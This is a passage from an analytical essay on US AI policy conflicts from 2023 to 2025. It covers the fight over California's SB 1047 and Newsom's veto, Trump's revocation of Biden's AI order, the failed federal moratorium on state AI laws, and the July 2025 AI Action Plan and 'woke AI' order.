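The firm had also entered politics before SB 1047 was introduced. Ben Horowitz announced in December 2023 that it would fund "techno-optimist" candidates. *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that by July 2024 it had given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. Since most of the firm's political money went to crypto, AI safety advocates were not its main reason for entering politics, though they gave it another reason to stay.

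Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill in June, which more than a hundred startup founders signed. They argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model rather than its developer. Some opponents warned that founders could go to prison. That claim had a small basis in fact, since early versions of the bill made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A founder could therefore have been prosecuted under the bill for lying to the state, but not for building a model that later did harm.

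Wiener answered a16z and Y Combinator in a letter of 1 July, saying that the leading laboratories had already accepted similar safety measures in the White House commitments and that the bill only spelled out what those commitments meant. In its reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) called his aim of protecting Californians laudable but said that the bill would hinder investment, weaken the country's lead in technology and fail to make anyone safer. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accused the firm of running a misleading campaign, but named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as good-faith critics of the bill.

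### Large companies, Democrats and academics

Most big AI companies opposed SB 1047, although the capture theory predicts that they would welcome such a law. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models, and Google also objected. In a letter on 21 August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should deal with the risks instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any particular provision, and that leaving California would not help because the law would apply to any company doing business there.

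OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the charge that it wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors. In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. When California came close to passing the milder bill, OpenAI asked the state to wait for Congress, which was not close to passing anything. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred one national rule, but the simpler explanation is that complying with a binding law would have been more burdensome than testifying in favor of regulation.

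Some of the most effective opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, whose House district includes part of San Jose, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected proven ones such as misinformation. She and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Several of these members represented Silicon Valley, and local industry probably influenced their views more than party did.

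The academics who joined them worried mostly about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* in August that the bill would hurt universities and small developers who depend on other people's code. She feared that a shutdown requirement would make them reluctant to build on models that might disappear. By then the bill applied that requirement only to copies the developer controlled, so this part of her argument was weak, though her wider point about liability was better. Li also had a commercial interest, since a16z had invested in her startup, World Labs. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech, most of whom had no such stake, signed letters against the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, supported it.

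### Anthropic asks for changes

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce detailed standards before any harm had happened. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed agency called the Frontier Model Division.

An Assembly committee made many of these changes on 15 August. It removed the planned division and the penalty of perjury, but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, and limited financial penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. Anthropic never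 fully endorsed the bill.

Anthropic's changes eased the bill's requirements for every company it covered, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Critics of Anthropic's lobbying could point to its clear influence on the text, but a firm trying to burden its rivals would have asked for stricter requirements.

The amendments didn't win over the main opponents. OpenAI sent its letter after the committee had acted, and the House Democrats stayed opposed. They may still have found the bill too burdensome, but OpenAI's call for federal action suggests they objected to any state law of this kind.

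### The votes and the polls

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In May only one senator had voted against a stricter version. The campaign had evidently lost the bill some votes, but not nearly enough to defeat it. A few Assembly Republicans, including Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

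Each side also had a poll. In late August, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported the bill and 13% opposed it. It had described to respondents a law that required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in support and 46% opposed. It had told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave the state.

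The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because a small startup could come under the law only by spending many millions of dollars on training. The Institute's question was accurate but didn't mention any costs. Few respondents were likely to know the bill, so both polls mostly measured how people react to a description. They are some evidence that voters like the idea of safety tests, but little evidence of whether voters wanted this particular law.

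### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

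Newsom's reasons for the veto were odd ones for Little Tech to celebrate. SB 1047 exempted small companies because it covered only very expensive models, and a law that followed his reasoning might cover many of those companies. He did warn against curtailing innovation, and earlier in September he had said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. But he agreed with the bill's advocates that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only law might be justified while Congress did nothing.

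CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The three sponsors called the decision a setback for responsible AI development worldwide (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). Newsom asked Li and other experts to help design "workable guardrails", and in 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53.

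Companies seem to have resisted the AI bills that threatened to cost them most, and in 2024 the most prominent of these came from safety advocates. Opponents did single out the frontier safety bill. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and none of them had provoked a national campaign. OpenAI even supported AB 3211, which would have required watermarks in AI-generated content. But business groups also fought AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination that safety advocates had not sponsored, and it died in the legislature that August.

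### The Republican platform and the investors

The campaign to repeal Biden's executive order began before SB 1047 and had different origins. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden issued the order and two months before Wiener introduced his bill, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". The Washington Times (2024) quoted the pledge after his election. Its timing is consistent with a backlash against Biden's order, and Trump's stated concern was censorship.

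The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's AI order in its July 2024 platform. The two-sentence AI plank calls the order "dangerous" and says it holds back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". It also pledges support for AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank does not mention extinction, doomers or testing. It directly follows a promise to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown".

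The complaint about ideology had some basis in the order, which told agencies to advance equity and civil rights. Defense One (2024) reported that the order had already led to guidance on the government's own use of AI, such as in deciding benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. A Republican who disliked Biden's policies on race and equality had enough reason to oppose the order without having heard of AI safety.

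In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the GOP platform's AI plank an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI law by executive decree. Safety advocates had wanted parts of the order, but Thierer objected to Biden going too far by himself, and that objection would apply to an order on almost any subject.

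Technology investors were moving towards Trump in the same weeks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who later became Trump's AI adviser, held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June. On 16 July, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), Horowitz and Andreessen announced they would support Trump. They discussed AI, cryptocurrency and the taxation of startups. They had several disputes with the Biden administration, any one of which might have been enough for them to back Trump. Horowitz later said he would also donate in support of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate and a personal friend.

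For Elon Musk, at least, support for Trump's repeal pledge did not imply hostility to safety rules. He endorsed Trump in July and became his largest donor, but in August he said that California should probably pass SB 1047. Musk had long warned that AI could be dangerous, and he also attacked what he called "woke AI", meaning systems that reflect liberal biases.

### Revocation and Executive Order 14179

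Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order was number 59, listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump condemned diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He gave no separate reason for ending the AI order.

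The revocation is weak evidence that Trump was targeting AI safety, since he was cancelling so many of Biden's decisions that he would very likely have revoked the order even if it had contained no safety provisions. Some of his supporters nevertheless saw it as a victory over the safety movement. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place". "Decels", short for decelerationists, is a hostile name for people who want to slow AI down.

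Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It made "global AI dominance" the country's policy and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. They had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

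The order named only two documents for revision, both budget office memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Neither concerned frontier models. Trump did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which stayed open for the time being. Its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the reporting duties he had just abolished.

The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), put more emphasis on business. In it, the White House said that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and deploy AI. By December 2025 this had become Trump's main explanation for the repeal, and in his order on state AI laws he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry." The phrase is strong, since the main requirement Biden's order placed on developers was to file reports.

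### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. According to The Washington Times (2025), Vance said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" and that the way to win it was to build power plants and chip factories.

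Neither the Republican platform's AI plank nor Trump's two January orders had used the phrase "AI safety". Vance treated it in his speech as the name of a mistaken approach, so the speech is better evidence than any of those documents that safety advocates had become a target. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the change and praised him for rejecting risk-averse, European-style regulation.

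Safety was only one of the subjects of Vance's Paris speech. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported it as a rebuke to Europe. Vance criticised the European Union's rules on privacy and online content, which American companies had resented for years and which are unrelated to catastrophic risk. He also mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as a Black man, and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. Near the end he said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025).

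Vance also adopted the investors' argument about regulatory capture. Seven months after Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda, he promised to keep "Big Tech, 'little tech,' and all other developers on a level playing field" (The Daily Signal, 2025). He had been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund. In July 2024, as a senator, he had warned that premature regulation would entrench the leading companies.

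In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance advised governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, and to find out who would benefit. The advice was sensible, but it did not describe what had just happened with SB 1047 in California. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed the bill, and Anthropic, the large developer that came closest to supporting it, had first asked legislators to weaken it.

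## The failed federal moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans tried to suspend nearly all state AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed such a moratorium in 2024, the year of SB 1047 and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing on 8 May 2025. According to PBS, Sam Altman told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. Three days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee included a moratorium in its draft section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the centre of Trump's agenda.

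### What the House text would have barred

Section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing their laws and rules on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". It defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition would cover a bank's statistical credit score.

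The draft exempted state laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI or that streamlined permits and other procedures for adopting it. States could place a substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design or liability, only if federal law imposed it or a general law applied it equally to comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and reflect actual costs.

Supporters and critics disagreed about how much state law these exceptions would preserve. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, concluded that states could still enforce consumer protection and civil rights laws against AI companies, as long as those laws did not single AI out. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support for that claim in the committee's text or in the version the House passed. The committee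 had joined its four conditions with "and", so a court could have required a law to meet all four, including that its main purpose be to help AI.

On the strict reading, the moratorium would have covered laws that never mention AI. Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative in Minnesota, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that his state would probably lose the profiling rules in its new privacy law, although they do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Some opponents treated that reading as certain. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee website warned that state usury laws would be "powerless" against lenders that used AI, but that would not have been true if courts had accepted Thierer's interpretation.

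Before the floor vote, House Republicans rewrote the ban to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce, and exempted laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, as IAPP reported. The bill also covered taxes, health care and immigration, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had not known the provision was in the bill and said she would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

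### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. They could avoid a filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain fiscal bills by a simple majority. But the Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill may contain. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to another policy goal. A provision that changes neither spending nor revenue can stay only if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, judges whether each provision complies, and keeping a provision that violates the rule takes 60 votes.

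The House had paired its moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems with AI. Castro (2025), in *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US*, argued that the two belonged together because differing state laws would delay the federal upgrade. Weil thought the connection "strains credulity". He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had rejected a higher minimum wage and legal status for some immigrants, both of which would have affected the budget much more directly. Weil had the better argument, since the Commerce Department could buy software even if Colorado and Tennessee kept their AI laws in force.

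Cruz tried to solve the problem by tying the ban to federal funding. The text his committee released on 5 June added $500 million to BEAD, the existing $42.45 billion programme for extending broadband, and required states to observe the moratorium in return for funding. Inside Global Tech (2025) said the link to federal spending made a favourable ruling more likely. Cruz also called the measure a "temporary pause", though it would still have lasted ten years. His version omitted the House's exemption for criminal laws. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, the omission could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

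The new fund was only about 1% the size of the existing one, so a state that valued its AI laws could have refused the extra money at little cost. The condition would have been far more powerful if it also put the existing money at risk. Cruz said it did not, but Bullock and Arnold (2025), of LawAI, a legal research group with ties to the AI safety field, disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*. They explained that one subsection limited the condition to new money, but another let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the condition, without specifying which funds. A state that accepted even a small part of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law could therefore have lost its entire broadband award.

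The parliamentarian cleared Cruz's text on the weekend of 21 June, then reopened her review. On 27 June she ruled that the provision could stay only if the condition applied solely to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz revised the text, but his office said that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was "still wrong" about the older money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. The article explained that the Commerce Department could take back a state's existing award if the state accepted new funding and then violated the moratorium.

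Arnold and Bullock (2025) raised another objection in a LawAI memo of 26 June, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. They warned that private companies could probably use the provision in court to block state AI laws. Courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. They argued that a state's promise not to enforce its laws can be a condition of a grant, but a third party's right to sue cannot. The parliamentarian does not appear to have ruled on the point.

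### One national rule or a patchwork

The moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, trade associations and venture capitalists. Frazier and Thierer also listed Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, among those who argued for a moratorium.

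Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that companies needed one national rule. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, in Fortune (2025). According to Frazier and Thierer, legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. A company that sells the same model everywhere might have to file different reports and commission different audits in each state, and such fixed costs burden startups most.

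Supporters also said that slowing American companies would help China. Lutnick said the moratorium would let companies build technology for the military and critical industries without interference from "anti-innovation politicians". He and others assumed that state rules would slow the leading developers enough to help China, though most of the state laws then in force dealt with uses such as deepfakes.

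Frazier and Thierer also cited precedents. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, and in 1998 it limited state taxes on internet access. It did not write new federal rules to replace the state ones in either case. Weil replied that those laws covered narrow subjects, while the moratorium would have overridden state policy on privacy, elections, children's mental health and public safety.

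Critics had other replies to the patchwork argument. Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, pointed out that many industries already cope with different state and local rules. The Center for American Progress argued that the largest companies could afford to comply and mainly wanted less scrutiny. It also accused the industry of helping to create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state laws with a single standard.

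Differing state laws impose real costs, and Congress often has good reason to set a uniform standard. But the moratorium would have blocked state AI rules for ten years without setting a national standard, while Congress decided whether to write one. Supporters answered that general laws against fraud and discrimination would still protect the public, but this depended on the disputed reading of the exceptions. Their argument would have been much stronger if they had offered a federal law along with the ban.

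### The opposition

Large numbers of state officials opposed the moratorium. MeriTalk reported a letter from more than 260 state lawmakers. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in another. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, put the number of state attorneys general opposed at 40, while other accounts gave 37. Many of these officials were defending laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo new protections for children, and that her legislature would have to wait two years to respond.

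The moratorium's opponents outside government had little in common politically. The Markup listed the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among them, and the conservative Heritage Foundation was also opposed. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots and social media. The Writers Guild of America East, which represents screenwriters and other writers, urged people to call their senators, and dockworkers objected that states would no longer be able to protect jobs from automation.

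AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. So did Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the *New York Times*. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against its policies. Anthropic sells its models nationally and would have saved money without state rules, so its position ran against one commercial interest. But it also had a commercial reason to protect its reputation for caution, because it sells AI to businesses and governments.

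The populist right drove much of the campaign against the moratorium. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, called it an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. They distrusted technology companies for what they saw as censorship of conservatives. AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban on state* quoted Thierer calling Republican hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor" in the moratorium's defeat.

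### The five-year compromise and the vote

If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans could defeat it. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, but on 29 June she reached a deal with Cruz to cut it from ten years to five and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cited a report that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. Trump had reportedly approved the compromise.

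Broadband Breakfast reported that the exemptions applied only to state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A coalition of more than 130 groups pointed out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* that a law written to deal with AI will usually burden AI more than other technology. In the same compilation, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the compromise could suspend even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the law against imitating performers' voices, which Blackburn particularly wanted to protect.

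On Monday morning Davis told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original and asked for an hour of his programme to attack it. Nguyen reconstructed the rest of the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Davis claimed that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she withdrew, and Davis urged Trump's aides to keep the president out of the dispute. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that she could not accept the language because it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them, bringing the number of Republicans to four.

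Cruz withdrew the compromise, and Trump made no statement in its favour. At about four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted against removing it. He opposed the larger budget bill, so his vote is not clear evidence that he supported the moratorium.

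The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was in the Senate. Lobbyists and Republican staff had expected the compromise to survive until Monday afternoon. Once Collins joined Blackburn, Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail and had angered their governors. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous support for state AI laws. It attributed the defeat to the measure's drafting and the constraints of reconciliation.

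On 4 July, Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that wrote the original text, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy. Later that month, Trump's AI Action Plan took up the idea of using federal money to discourage state AI laws. Congressional Republicans tried again to preempt state laws in November.

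### How much the safety groups contributed

AI safety groups' best claim to have influenced the result is their legal work. LawAI published its warning about broadband money before the parliamentarian's ruling of 27 June, but Democrats were raising the same problem, and it is not clear that LawAI's work affected her decision. Its work in the final days is easier to trace. On Sunday night, within hours of the compromise, LawAI published an analysis showing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Transformer reported that several advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

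The reason Blackburn gave for withdrawing that evening closely matched LawAI's criticism, but she had heard the same objection from many other people. Common Sense Media and the coalition of 130 groups also attacked the exemptions on Monday, and Bannon and Davis were flooding Senate offices with calls. LawAI may have supplied the argument that others repeated, but no public record shows what changed Blackburn's mind. Her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

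Jason Van Beek, a safety advocate who heads government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, gave the credit to others, telling Nguyen that events had "basically" gone the way Davis and Bannon described. This is fairly strong evidence, because people tend to exaggerate their own part in a victory. It isn't conclusive, since the Institute would need conservative allies in the next fight and had reason to flatter them.

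The successful campaign also had little to do with catastrophic risk. Senator Blackburn wrote about sexual images of children, copyright and the imitation of musicians' voices in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (Blackburn, 2025), an essay published a week after the vote. She did not mention loss of control or biological weapons. Greene came closest to the safety advocates' concerns when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, though she also framed her objection as a matter of states' rights.

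On the Senate floor, Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted states to impose "woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He named no AI safety organisation or donor, though he would have had good reason to if he believed that a safety network had beaten him.

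The moratorium would probably have faced overwhelming opposition from state officials and child-safety groups even if no AI safety organisation had existed. The AI safety groups may have mattered more on the last weekend, when the outcome depended on one or two Republicans and on the wording of an exemption that few people had read closely. Bannon was not an ally of these groups, and after the vote he named Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Sacks as four people he did not trust to control AI.

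### Which state laws supporters wanted to stop

Estimates of how many laws the moratorium would have blocked vary with the definition of an AI law. The Markup cited a Stanford count of 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws on automation, including deepfake bans and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, put the number in force at nearly 100, with about 1,000 proposals pending.

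No state law in force in July 2025 set safety requirements for frontier models to prevent a catastrophe. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the bill that came closest, and Brookings noted that other states had turned to regulating particular harms after broad bills failed. The laws that the moratorium would have suspended at that time therefore covered almost every kind of AI regulation except the kind safety advocates most wanted.

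Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, used two bills that had not yet become law as examples of a harmful patchwork, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act. Both would have required AI developers to report on safety and undergo outside audits. Thierer had conceived the moratorium, so his choice of examples suggests that its designers had frontier safety bills in mind. The moratorium would also have stopped those bills from taking effect for a decade, so counting only existing laws greatly understates what safety advocates stood to lose.

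Other supporters had different complaints. Cruz attacked "woke AI", a phrase that fits discrimination laws better than tests for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Fournier, who chaired Students for Trump and worked for an AI startup, wanted to restrain California and New York but did not single out their safety bills in his public argument. Moreno and Altman objected to the number of different rules, regardless of what they required.

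Republicans wrote the moratorium so broadly that nearly everyone with a state law to defend opposed it. A ban limited to frontier safety rules would have left the ELVIS Act, child-safety laws and deepfake laws alone, giving Blackburn and most of the governors little reason to object. The choice of broad language suggests that companies and their allies wanted relief from AI regulation in general, and that the safety bills were one of several things they hoped to stop.

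## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy that Trump had ordered in January. The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres and power plants, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed it along with David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a policy adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter. Ball had criticised SB 1047.

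Trump announced three related executive orders the same day at an event hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum, a technology policy group, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Sacks hosts the podcast with other technology investors.

The plan consisted of recommendations to federal agencies and had no legal force. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025) called them nonbinding policy goals. The three orders, which did bind agencies, dealt with exports of American AI, permits for data centres, and political bias in the AI systems that the government buys.

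### Provisions against regulation

In the provision that most resembled the moratorium, the White House told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal spending, to work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related funding programmes. Those agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness" of the award. The plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that were "not unduly restrictive to innovation", perhaps with the Republican governors who had fought the moratorium in mind.

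This was a much weaker tool than the moratorium, since a state could keep its law and forgo the money. The provision could also be read narrowly, because it depended on whether a state's law made the funding less effective. A state law restricting AI in hospitals might interfere with a grant for AI in nursing, but a ban on election deepfakes would not. But CFO Dive pointed out that the White House had not defined "burdensome" rules or specified which funds counted as AI-related. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that applied the same idea to broadband money.

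The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable services, to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The evaluation would not itself change any state law, and a law on hiring software, for example, seems unlikely to interfere with the regulation of telephone networks.

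The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, could do more on its own authority. It can close its investigations and reopen its orders, though it needs a judge to lift a court injunction. The plan called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the agency's past orders and settlements, to decide which to change or cancel. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

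The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that NIST published in 2023. These subjects had little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, so editing it would not directly change anyone's legal duties. It could still have some effect on state law, because Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination let companies cite compliance with the framework as part of a legal defence.

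The plan sided with SB 1047's opponents on open models. It said that the decision to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that government should create a supportive environment. Its first reason was that startups could use open models without depending on a closed provider. Anjney Midha of a16z had made a similar argument against the California bill. The plan's introduction also quoted Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". But the plan offered open developers little beyond better access to computing power and meetings to encourage small businesses to use their models, and it did not promise them immunity from state law.

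Safety advocates had reason to dislike the provisions on state funding and open models. An agency might call New York's pending RAISE Act burdensome, and developers cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights. The other provisions mostly concerned consumer protection, communications and what Republicans regarded as left-wing ideology. Together, the plan's provisions suggest general hostility to AI regulation more than a campaign against people worried about catastrophe.

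### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), deals more directly with how AI models behave than the other two orders. It allows agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

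The order applied only to government purchases, and Trump wrote in it that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company that wanted federal contracts had to accept new terms. If it broke them and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the company for removing the system. OMB had 120 days to write detailed guidance, which could make exceptions for national security systems.

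Trump justified the order with examples of bias. One image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another model had generated the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a phrase that safety advocates reserve for human extinction. At the signing Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

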